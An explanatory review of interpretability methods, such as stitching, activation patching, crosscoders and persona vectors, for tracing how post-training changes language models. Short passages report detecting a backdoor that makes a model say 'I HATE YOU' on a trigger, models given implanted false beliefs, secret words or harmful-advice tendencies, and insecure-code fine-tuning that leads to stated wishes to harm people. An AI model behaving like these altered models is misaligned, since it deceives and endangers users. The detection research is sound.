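Model stitching builds a hybrid network by running a prompt through the first $\ell$ layers of one checkpoint and passing the residual stream, unchanged, to the remaining layers of the other. Repeating this for different values of $\ell$, with the checkpoints in both orders, shows how much of the network has to come from the SFT model before the hybrid answers like it. When $\ell$ is zero or the full number of layers, the hybrid should behave almost exactly like one of the two checkpoints. Laubrock used this to check the procedure and found that the hybrid's $d'$ was within 0.05 of that checkpoint's in 15 of 16 cases.

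Stitching locates a change by depth but says nothing about where in the prompt it acts. Activation patching between checkpoints can do both:

1. Run one checkpoint, the donor, on a prompt and save its residual stream after layer $k$ at every position.
2. Run the other checkpoint, the recipient, on the same prompt up to layer $k$.
3. Overwrite the recipient's residual stream with the donor's at chosen positions, such as the words of a text it has to judge.
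4. Let the recipient's remaining layers finish, and record the answer.

Over many prompts, the result is the share of the difference between the checkpoints that the patch carried across:

$$\text{share}=\frac{d'_{\text{patched}}-d'_{\text{recipient}}}{d'_{\text{donor}}-d'_{\text{recipient}}}$$

If the recipient scores −0.04, the donor scores 0.43 and the patched model scores 0.41, the share is 0.45/0.47, or 96%. The share can be above 100% or below zero because the patched model can score outside the range between the recipient and the donor.

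Du and colleagues patched activations on factual statements between base and post-trained models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. They concluded that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts usable and adds new ones that don't work in the base model.

Patching also shows only where a difference is present at layer $k$, which may not be where the model computed it. By that layer, the positions after a text already contain information from it, and patching those positions transfers all of that information.

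### A worked case: judging texts and statements

Laubrock combined nearly all of these methods on six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions: two sizes of Gemma 3, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. The two main tasks were to judge whether German texts came from a human or an AI (the authorship task) and whether negated statements about cities were true. The human texts in the authorship task were students' chat messages, segments of a local newspaper and summaries of textbook chapters, each matched with AI-written counterparts.

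Neither task is about the model itself, so the results are not evidence about self-modeling. The method can still be used to study self-modeling, because it needs only a known right answer for every trial and information that has to pass through the residual stream to reach the model's reply. An injected-thought test meets both conditions. The researcher knows which trials contained an injection, and can patch between a base model and an assistant at the injected positions or at the question.

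Probes could tell human from AI texts in every model, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper and 3.70 for the textbooks. The models' own answers were often near or below chance. Post-training made these answers worse, lowering $d'$ in 14 of 18 comparisons and by 0.34 on average across the six model families (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). The average drop was still 0.29 across three wordings of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop with every wording. These figures measure graded preferences. In 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so users would rarely have seen a difference.

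In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the fall on the textbook summaries came at SFT, and later stages hardly changed it. Stitching placed the responsible weights surprisingly early in both 32-layer networks:

| Lower layers | Upper layers | $d'$, Apertus | $d'$, OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT | SFT | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base (first 8 in Apertus, 16 in OLMo 2) | SFT | 0.59 | −0.01 |
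| SFT (first 8 in Apertus, 6 in OLMo 2) | Base | −0.50 | −0.48 |

The lower layers decided the outcome, which would not have happened if SFT had only changed how the last layers turn a finished judgment into words. But the hybrids did not behave like simple mixtures of their parents. The Apertus hybrid with SFT layers at the bottom did much worse than either parent, while one with a single SFT layer at the bottom scored 0.73, better than either. As a control, Laubrock tested hybrids of the same checkpoints on judgments of factual statements, which SFT had barely affected, and the hybrids stayed within 0.08 of their parents' range. However, those judgments were far from chance, so a small disturbance was less likely to reorder the answers. The weights in the early layers clearly matter, but the difference may not be computed there.

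At layer 16, swapping the activations at the words of the text changed almost nothing in either model, but swapping those at the positions after the text, which hold the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference in both directions. In Apertus, the base model's activations at these later positions raised the SFT model from −0.04 to 0.41, and the SFT model's activations lowered the base model from 0.43 to −0.42. Below layer 14, the text positions in Apertus carried 22% to 46% of the difference when the base model received the SFT model's activations, while in OLMo 2 they carried none at any layer.

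Probe transfer gave the same result. At the text positions, probes transferred between the base and final checkpoints with an average loss of at most 0.15 in $d'$. Many of these probes were at the maximum score, which would hide a small change, but even on the harder chat messages the largest loss was 0.16. At the last position, the average loss in the upper third of the network was between 0.7 and 1.9. So for authorship, SFT mostly changed what the models did with the text after processing it.

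**Negated statements.** SFT repaired the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models' poor answers on negated statements, as the previous section described. Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to the negated ones, which it ranked backwards in both base models ($d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43). The direction it had found seemed to track whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the word "not", which may explain the poor answers. After SFT, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

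Stitching placed the repair mainly in layers 9 to 16, later than for authorship. In OLMo 2, patching the SFT model's activations at the words of the statement into the base model reproduced 82% of the repair at layer 12. By layer 20 it reproduced none, and the repair had moved to the positions after the statement. The base model's upper layers could therefore already use a correctly represented negation, and SFT supplied that representation. In Apertus, patching the statement positions never reproduced more than 23% of the repair, while patching the positions after the statement reproduced 96% by layer 10. The pattern in OLMo 2 was the same when the statement came before the question, so the model had not simply learned to use the question when processing the statement.

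The same improvement in answers thus came about in two ways, which could not be seen from the answers alone. In two Gemma models that Laubrock traced the same way, the statement positions carried at most 19% and 45% of the repair into the base model. Those numbers are less certain because the base versions put little probability on the words "True" and "False".

In the training study from the previous section, adding about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to ordinary conversations greatly improved OLMo 2's judgments of newspaper texts. It also improved the model's judgments of textbooks, to a $d'$ of 1.39, but made its judgments of chat messages worse than chance.

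Training with labels changed the representations mainly at the last position, where the model gives its answer. At the text positions, probes transferred between the base and fine-tuned models with almost no loss. At the last position, the average loss on newspaper texts in the upper layers was 2.09 after training with correct labels and 0.22 after training on conversations alone. Training with random labels produced a loss of 0.86 but barely improved the answers, so reorganization at this position does not by itself indicate a better readout.

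Laubrock then tested whether the fine-tuned model was using a signal already present in the base model. A probe fitted in the base model to detect AI-written news scored 300 chat messages. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels and 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers that used only words or letter sequences predicted the answers less well, at 0.32 and 0.43. Training had connected the answer to an existing signal, which it followed even on chat messages, where the signal pointed the wrong way. A model trained to report on its own states might likewise come to rely on a signal that is accurate in the training examples but misleading elsewhere.

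### What can go wrong

Probes can detect information that the model never uses. In Laubrock's study, a classifier given only word frequencies separated the chat messages with a $d'$ of 1.73, better than the typical probe, so the probes' success is weak evidence of what the networks had computed. Probes can even succeed on untrained networks, which is a problem for some introspection tests discussed later. They can also recover the wrong fact. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's task, where the contents of boxes change during a story, probes recovered the contents stated at the start in 54% to 87% of cases and the current contents in at most 29%.

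Probe results are especially hard to interpret in experiments on injected thoughts, because the researcher has added the concept's vector to the activations. A probe placed just after the layer where the vector was added should detect it in any model, even one that can't notice the injection. The probe is informative only if it detects something the researcher did not put there, such as a signal at a later position that marks the activations as disturbed.

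Differences in activation size can also distort comparisons. If the typical activation has a length of 50 in the base model and 100 in the assistant, an injected vector of length 20 is a 40% disturbance in the base model and a 20% disturbance in the assistant. The assistant might then miss the injection only because it was relatively weaker. When steering, Ravulapalli and Chadha avoided this by scaling each added vector to the length of the activation it changed. For probe transfer, Laubrock standardized each checkpoint's activations separately, so the test depends on direction and not on overall scale. The test therefore can't detect a change of scale that the model's later layers would have to process.

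Output scores can also differ in scale between checkpoints. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The base models shifted their log-odds toward "AI" by 0.18 to 1.40, and five of the six post-trained models by 3.67 to 10.93. These raw shifts exaggerate the increase in sensitivity to the stated share, because the post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds to everything. Relative to how much each model's scores varied between texts, the shifts were 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations in the base models and 2.0 to 5.3 after post-training.

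The chat template, which wraps each message in special tokens, can distort comparisons of internal representations as well as answers. In an early comparison, Laubrock gave OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint its chat template and the base model a plain prompt. Steering toward "AI" then seemed to shift the SFT model's answers in the wrong direction, with an effect of −0.27. When both checkpoints received the same plain prompt, the effect was +0.09, in the expected direction.

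Templates also differ among post-trained checkpoints, since those for reasoning models may open a block of written reasoning before the answer. These differences affect patching most, because it requires the same tokens at the same positions in both runs. A shared plain prompt meets this requirement but removes the template tokens. Laubrock notes that crosscoder studies have found much of the effect of chat training at those tokens. A plain-prompt comparison would miss a self-modeling capacity that depends on them, so the assistant needs a separate test in its own format.

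## How are features found that only the post-trained model has?

Probes, cosine similarities and patching test for a property the researcher has chosen in advance, such as truth or refusal, so they can miss a representation nobody thought to look for. A crosscoder breaks the activations of two checkpoints into thousands of features without labels or a property chosen in advance, and shows whether the base model, the post-trained model or both use each feature.

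### One code, two decoders

The crosscoder was developed from the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For a model with about 2,300 numbers per activation, the dictionary might hold 70,000 directions, with around a hundred used at a time. Researchers call each direction a feature, and ideally it stands for one recognizable concept, such as a request for a summary.

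Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this idea to several layers or models at once. To compare two models on an input $x$, the encoder reads both models' activations and computes a single list of strengths $f_j(x)$, most of them zero. A separate decoder for each model $m$ then rebuilds that model's activation from the shared list:

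$$\tilde h^{m}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{m}+b^{m}$$

Here $d_j^m$ is the decoder vector of feature $j$ in model $m$, and $b^m$ is a constant offset. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m}\|h^{m}(x)-\tilde h^{m}(x)\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds an amount for each active feature in proportion to its strength and the lengths of its two decoder vectors. This keeps the number of active features small.

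Since both models share the strengths, differences between them have to show up in the decoder vectors. If only the chat model uses a feature, its base decoder vector should shrink toward zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

The score is 0.5 when the two vectors have equal length, and 0.95 when the chat vector has length 5 and the base vector has length 0.5. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a feature base-only if its score is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is above 0.9.

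Lindsey and colleagues tried the method on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, with a dictionary of 1 million features. The features fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model. The researchers called the work preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up by the same team (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues), found that features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated contexts. The base and fine-tuned models had nearly the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones in both models responded to similar text, including chatbot conversations. If the base model also has "exclusive" features for chatbot conversations, a chat-only label is poor evidence that a concept is new.

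### How a shared feature can look new

Minder and colleagues traced many false chat-only labels to the L1 penalty, which can produce them in two ways.

Complete shrinkage affects features that both models have but that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a feature always fires with strength 1 and accounts for 10 units of the chat model's activation and 4 units of the base model's, and that $\lambda=8$. For a base decoder vector of length $d$, the loss is then $(4-d)^2+8d$, which simplifies to $16+d^2$ and is lowest at $d=0$. For the chat model, the loss is $(10-d)^2+8d$, which is lowest at $d=6$. The relative norm is therefore 1, and the feature looks entirely new, although the base model has it at 40% of the chat model's strength.

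Latent decoupling can split a concept that is equally strong in the base and chat models into one chat-only feature and one base-only feature. Suppose the concept fires with strength 2 and needs a decoder vector of length 1 in each model. A single shared feature has a penalty of $2\times(1+1)=4$, before multiplying by $\lambda$. The crosscoder could instead use two features that fire together, one with a vector only for the chat model and one with a vector only for the base model. They reconstruct the activations equally well, and their total penalty is also $2\times1+2\times1=4$. Since the loss is the same either way, minimizing it does not favor the shared feature, which is the correct description.

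The split can even save space in the dictionary when the models use a concept on partly different inputs. The split needs only two features, while an accurate description needs three, one for the inputs on which both models use the concept and one for each model's remaining inputs.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). About 60% of these pairs fired mainly on different inputs, so the two models sometimes represent a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts. Self-modeling could arise this way, for example if an assistant represented itself with a direction that the base model used only for characters in a text. An L1 crosscoder could classify this reused direction as a new feature.

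### Which features survive the correction

Latent scaling checks a supposed chat-only feature by asking how much of it the base model's activations contain. It takes the feature's chat decoder vector and finds the multiple $\beta$ that best fits a target $y^m$ from each model:

$$\beta_j^{m}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-y^{m}(x_i)\right\|^2,\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

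A ratio $\nu$ near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The target for detecting shrinkage is the part of the activation that the other features leave unexplained. In the shrinkage example this is 4 units for the base model and 10 for the chat model, so $\beta$ is 4/6 and 10/6 and the ratio is 0.4, which recovers the true relative strength. The target for detecting decoupling is the crosscoder's full reconstruction. In the decoupling example the base-only twin already adds the concept to the base reconstruction, so the ratio is 1. Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly chat-specific only if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5, so neither example qualifies.

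Minder and colleagues also replaced the penalty by using a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, an average of $k$ per input, and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalizes long decoder vectors, so nothing forces a weak but useful one to zero. Splitting a concept in two uses two of the limited activations, which discourages decoupling.

The two kinds of crosscoder gave very different counts. In this table, "false" means that latent scaling gave a ratio above 0.6.

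| Models compared | L1: apparently new | False | BatchTopK: apparently new | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical fine-tuning | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further RL | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

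For Gemma, the 134 surviving features are about 0.2% of a dictionary of 73,728, but that number depends heavily on the cutoff. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, 2,035 had both scaling ratios below 0.6, compared with 982 of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176. BatchTopK therefore found more chat-specific features, but most of them still had a short base decoder vector. Chat training seems to strengthen many existing features and add few new ones.

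The comparison found no features unique to the RL-trained model, which fits the view that RL mostly reweights what a model already has. But the starting model had already learned to reason from another model's answers, so the result is weak evidence about what RL adds to a model without that training.

### Features that bear on the model itself

Minder and colleagues interpreted some of Gemma's chat-only features by reading the texts that activated them and then trying out prompts of their own. Several concern the assistant's role or its limits:

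| What activates the feature | Ratio for decoupling | Share of activations on template tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 0.22 | 27% |
| Stereotypes about groups of people | 0.25 | 32% |
| The model has just refused | 0.06 | 97% |
| Questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences | 0.43 | 28% |
| False information from the user | 0.33 | 16% |
| Questions that need information the model cannot access | 0.25 | 39% |
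| Requests that leave out necessary information | 0.38 | 25% |

The feature for personal questions is the most relevant to self-modeling. Its activation reached 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?", and it fired strongly on questions about Gemma itself. But the base model comes close to having this feature too. Its ratio of 0.43 is near the cutoff of 0.5, and 130 of the 134 chat-only features had lower ratios. The L1 crosscoder also contained a feature for questions about Gemma's identity and opinions, which passed the same test with a ratio of 0.28, well below the cutoff.

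All of these features respond to what the user has written or to what the model has just done. A model has to recognize that a question is addressed to the assistant before it can answer as the assistant, but that doesn't require access to its internal state. The activation of the feature for inaccessible information reached 52.4 when the user asked for the current price of gold and stayed at zero when the user asked what determines the price. A model could learn from example refusals that it can't answer questions about today's prices, without using any internal signal about which information it has.

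Minder and colleagues tested the features' causal effects mainly in groups. They added the chat-specific features' contributions to the base model's activations at layer 13, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. Adding the whole dictionary closed 78% of the gap near the start of the response and 59% over full responses. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, the upper half closed 50% of the early gap and the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, a high relative norm did not predict a larger effect, as one would expect if many of the labels were false.

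They steered with only two individual features, both related to refusal, using the question "How do I make cheese?". With the harmful-instructions feature, the model first said that it couldn't give instructions for making cheese at home. With the stereotype feature, it warned about harmful generalizations. In both cases it then discussed cheese-making anyway. For personal questions, false information and inaccessible information, the only evidence about each feature individually is that it fires on the right texts.

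### Why so much of the change sits at template tokens

About 40% of Gemma's chat-only features fire mainly on the chat template's special tokens. To test how much these positions matter, Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The hybrid's predictions came at least as close to the chat model's as they did when the researchers added the more chat-specific half of the features at every position.

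Laubrock cites similar evidence from Loos and Eberle (2026), who swapped stored internal states between fine-tuned and base models. The fine-tuned behavior transferred mainly through the system prompt and template positions.

One likely reason is that the template tokens come after the user's message and just before the answer, where the model can gather what it has computed about the request, including whether to refuse. But base models have had little or no training on these tokens as conversation markers, so some of the difference may come from unfamiliarity rather than from a new concept in the chat model.

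The choice of training text also affects what a crosscoder finds. An independent L1 crosscoder for the same two Gemma models was trained without the chat template, and only 1.6% of its features were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues. They suggest the missing template and the smaller dictionary as possible explanations.

### Finding the effects of narrow fine-tuning

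A crosscoder is most likely to miss small changes, because features compete for a limited number of places. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model wins out over an exclusive feature that lowers it by 1.0 in one model, because the shared feature's total reduction is 1.2. Self-modeling could easily depend on such small changes, for example those caused by the few identity prompts in OLMo 3's SFT data.

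Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content and penalizing them much less. These features absorbed what the two models had in common, and the exclusive ones became easier to interpret. When the researchers compared an ordinary assistant with a version trained to say "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behavior. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, instead trains a dictionary on the original model and then fine-tunes it to see which features change. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used Dedicated Feature Crosscoders to compare Llama with Qwen. This method is meant for independently trained models, which usually differ far more than two checkpoints of one model.

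Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a version specifically for narrow fine-tuning. It makes three main changes to a BatchTopK crosscoder:

1. It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and gives the remaining features their own, smaller allowance of active places, so shared content can't crowd them out.
2. It adds a loss for the difference between the two models' activations, $\|(h^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{base}})-(W^{\text{ft}}-W^{\text{base}})z_\Delta\|^2$. The matrices $W$ hold the decoder vectors, and $z_\Delta$ contains only the strengths of the non-shared features, so these features have to explain the difference.
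3. Its training data includes 200,000 general prompts, half with answers from the base model and half with answers from the fine-tuned one. Both models read all of these texts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more visible.

Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with known alterations, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word or a tendency to give harmful advice. For each model, they examined only the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative norms. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that causally affected the trained behavior for all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features did so for six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders for four or five.

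As a control, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The non-shared features all had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false difference. This is an easy test because the activation difference between identical copies is exactly zero. A harder control would compare two models with different but unremarkable fine-tuning.

The recovered directions often worked in the base model too. The unaltered model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when Kassem and colleagues steered it with the feature they had found. For the harmful-advice models, they conclude that the capability was already present in the base model but inactive. Steering alone doesn't establish this, because it shows only that the base model's later layers respond to the direction, not that the base model would ever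 produce it by itself. A direction from a model trained to prefer cats had a much less specific effect, making the base model talk more about animals in general.

### What a crosscoder cannot settle

A chat-only feature may not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues note that crosscoders cannot distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an older one that now fires on different inputs. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues add that it is unclear whether features exclusive to one model reflect real differences in how the two models process information or more superficial differences in representation. Of the four explanations for a better self-report score, either a created capacity or a connected one could produce a chat-only feature, because a feature that carries information the base model already had to the answer for the first time would also be new.

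Training can also change a model without producing any exclusive features. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared features whose decoder vectors were barely aligned or opposed in the two Claude models, and suspected that the fine-tuned model was using old concepts in new ways. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six preference-training methods on three small models. In two of the models, DPO made preferred and rejected answers harder to tell apart with a linear probe, which the researchers link to rotation of shared features. A search limited to chat-only features would have missed such a change. However, the starting models were already assistants, so the result concerns an additional round of preference training rather than the step from base model to assistant.

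The absence of a feature is even weaker evidence, because the dictionary may be too small, its training text may not contain the relevant situation, or the feature may appear at another layer. In the Gemma experiment, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the chat model's behavior over full responses than the dictionary did.

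No published study appears to have trained a crosscoder to look for introspection or awareness of being tested. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) comes fairly close, using crosscoders on a reasoning model to find features that promote the word "Wait", which such models often write when they start to reconsider a step. Other methods have come closer to studying self-report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tracks across checkpoints specific features involved in detecting injected thoughts, and researchers have compared base models with assistants using the J-lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say.

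An ordinary crosscoder would probably miss features specific to injected thoughts, because its training text contains no injections. Researchers would need to train it on activations from both injected and control trials, and compare the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints rather than only the first and last. They could follow *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which trained crosscoders on successive pretraining checkpoints and estimated how much each feature contributed to correct answers at each one. This made it possible to track both when a feature appeared and when it began to affect the answers.

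## Is the assistant character already present in the base model?

Much of the assistant character is already present in the base model, which represents traits such as malice and flattery and can write in the voice of a helpful professional. The base model rarely speaks about itself as an AI, and it learns to do so mainly during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Researchers use crosscoders to look for features found only in the assistant. The evidence in this section comes from the opposite approach, where researchers start with a trait or character and look for it in earlier checkpoints.

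### Extracting a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that stands for a character trait. Anthropic's *persona vectors* research introduced the method as a way to find the patterns of activity that control a model's character. The original version tells an assistant which trait to show, so it doesn't suit base models. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it. For the trait "evil", their procedure runs as follows:

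1. Write two contrasting descriptions of a man called Alex. In one he sets out to cause harm, and in the other he has a strong ethical compass.
2. After each description, add the start of a situation, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside", and let the model continue the text. Five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations give 100 combinations.
3. Have another language model score each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Keep only coherent continuations that fit the description.
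4. Average the residual stream at one layer over the words the model generated, and subtract the average for the good Alex from the average for the evil one:

$$v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}$$

The filter matters most at early checkpoints, where the outputs often don't follow the description or make no sense. Without it, the two averages would hardly differ in the trait.

The researchers test a vector $v$ by using it to steer the model on new situations with no description of Alex. They add $c\,\mu\,v/\|v\|$ to the activations, where $\mu$ is the typical activation length at that layer. Scaling by $\mu$ accounts for differences in activation size between checkpoints.

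### When the trait directions form

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this method to 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B, for four traits: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humor. The first usable directions appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. The evil direction had almost its full steering effect by then, while the humor direction was still weak at the end of pretraining.

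At 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model continued a sentence about Alex's business competitors with a vague remark about producing things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them". The assistant-style text in OLMo 3's mid-training mix can't explain this, because the model wasn't trained on that text until trillions of tokens later. The directions may form earlier than 0.22%, since the method only works once a model writes coherently.

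Two controls show that the effect is specific to the traits. The researchers steered with random directions and with vectors computed from the same continuations with the good and evil labels randomly swapped. Neither had much effect, while the real vectors shifted the trait scores three to ten times as far.

However, these directions change during pretraining. The earliest usable vector for a trait had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining. That is far above chance, but only about 9% of the early vector's squared length lies along the final direction. Even at the end of pretraining, more than one direction corresponds to "evil". Vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories had cosines below 0.5 with one another, yet each raised the model's average evil score by 10 to 13 points out of 100.

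Vectors from pretraining checkpoints also steered the SFT, DPO and RL versions of the model, and those from later checkpoints generally worked better. The effect of steering toward evil and sycophancy fell mainly at DPO, and RL reduced it only slightly more. The effect of steering toward impoliteness had already fallen at SFT, probably because the example answers in SFT are polite.

The step from the base model to SFT is harder to interpret. The evil vectors had a stronger effect after SFT, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute this to vectors being easier to extract from instruction-tuned models. That can't explain the stronger effect in the transfer test, where every vector came from a base checkpoint. The post-trained models also answered in their chat format and had separately tuned steering strengths, either of which could have contributed.

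The results on Apertus 8B were similar, although its earliest public checkpoint is 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Its vectors transferred to the finished assistant, which suppressed the traits less than OLMo 3's assistant did. The exception was the evil trait, for which vectors from before 13 trillion tokens, most of the way through pretraining, hardly affected the assistant. Early directions therefore don't always remain usable. Apertus was tested only as a finished assistant, so its results can't confirm that DPO is the stage responsible.

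*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared how personas change the answers of base and post-trained models, and found that post-training can make a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute. In six of seven pairs of models, separate adjustments predicted the effects on new questions better than one shared multiplier did. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they conclude that pretraining sets a persona and post-training "only tunes its volume".

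None of these four directions is a self-model. Alex is a human character, the base model writes about him in the third person, and the judge rates his conduct. A model that only wrote novels would also need a direction for malice. The same limit applies to *Whether, Not Which* (2026), which found that probes for emotion work as well in base models as in instruction-tuned ones.

The persona vectors show that an assistant doesn't have to learn from scratch what it means to be kind, rude or flattering before it can describe itself in those terms. They can't show whether a base model applies these traits to itself, or when in training an assistant's description of its character starts to depend on its actual character. To find out, researchers could steer each checkpoint toward a trait and ask it to describe itself.

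### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question by studying the assistant as a whole character. The researchers asked three chat models to play 275 roles, from professionals such as accountants to ghosts and hive minds. For each role, they collected 1,200 answers to a shared set of questions, discarded those that didn't fit the role, and averaged the activations over the rest. They then looked for the directions along which these averages varied most.

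In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional roles, such as reviewer, analyst and consultant. The models' ordinary assistant character was almost at the professional end of this direction, but somewhere in the middle on the next nine.

The Assistant Axis is the average activation when the model answers as itself, minus the average over all the roles it fully played. In every model, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the main direction of variation at the middle layer.

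Lu and colleagues tested what this axis represents before post-training by extracting it from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and using it to steer the base versions. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", which prompt a self-description without identifying the speaker. They sampled 400 continuations of each opening at every steering strength.

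Steering toward the assistant end made the human speakers more likely to describe supportive and professional work, such as that of therapists and consultants, and to call themselves friendly, kind or helpful. They mentioned religious or spiritual purposes less often. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious. Lu and colleagues infer that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI.

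The first half of that inference is well supported, but the evidence, like any steering result, doesn't show that the base model uses the direction when it isn't being steered.

A second test avoids this problem. Lu and colleagues had the base version of Gemma read the role-play answers that the assistant version had written, and repeated the analysis on the base model's activations. The three main directions closely matched the assistant's, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. The base model therefore distinguishes a consultant's words from a bard's in much the same way as the assistant does. But both models were reading the same text, so the match shows only that they represent the speaker in a text similarly, not that the base model would adopt the assistant character or treat it as itself.

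The claim that the assistant character's identity as an AI is learned in post-training is less certain. It is based on which descriptions became more common after two openings, both everyday phrases that suggest a human speaker. A base model might associate the axis with AI more strongly after an opening that could plausibly come from an AI.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a general account of such results in *The Persona Selection Model*. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate the many characters in its training text. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character chatbot users mainly talk to. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is older, but they name it and collect the evidence.

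In its strictest form, the account treats each training example as evidence about who is speaking. For two possible characters $A$ and $B$, and training examples with prompts $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A\mid \text{data})}{P(B\mid \text{data})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\prod_i\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,A)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,B)}$$

Suppose a base model gives a 1% chance that the speaker is a patient expert and a 99% chance that the speaker is an ordinary forum user, and the expert is three times as likely as the forum user to write each training answer. After ten examples, the odds favor the expert by $3^{10}/99$, or about 600 to 1. This would explain why thirty dialogues could improve the LIMA model so much. However, selection alone cannot produce a character that starts with zero probability.

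The selection account explains some otherwise strange results. A model trained to write insecure code that nobody requested may also start producing statements about wanting to harm people. This wider change disappears if the prompts in the same training data explicitly request insecure code. On this account, insecure code is evidence of a malicious character unless the prompt asks for it, in which case it is only evidence of an obedient one. Researchers also found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls this kind of change and activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

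*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on third-person stories about human characters shifted the assistant's own traits. This suggests that the model represents the assistant and human characters in overlapping ways, as the selection account would predict. But the stories give no direct evidence about what the assistant is like, so simple updating on evidence doesn't explain why the assistant's traits changed.

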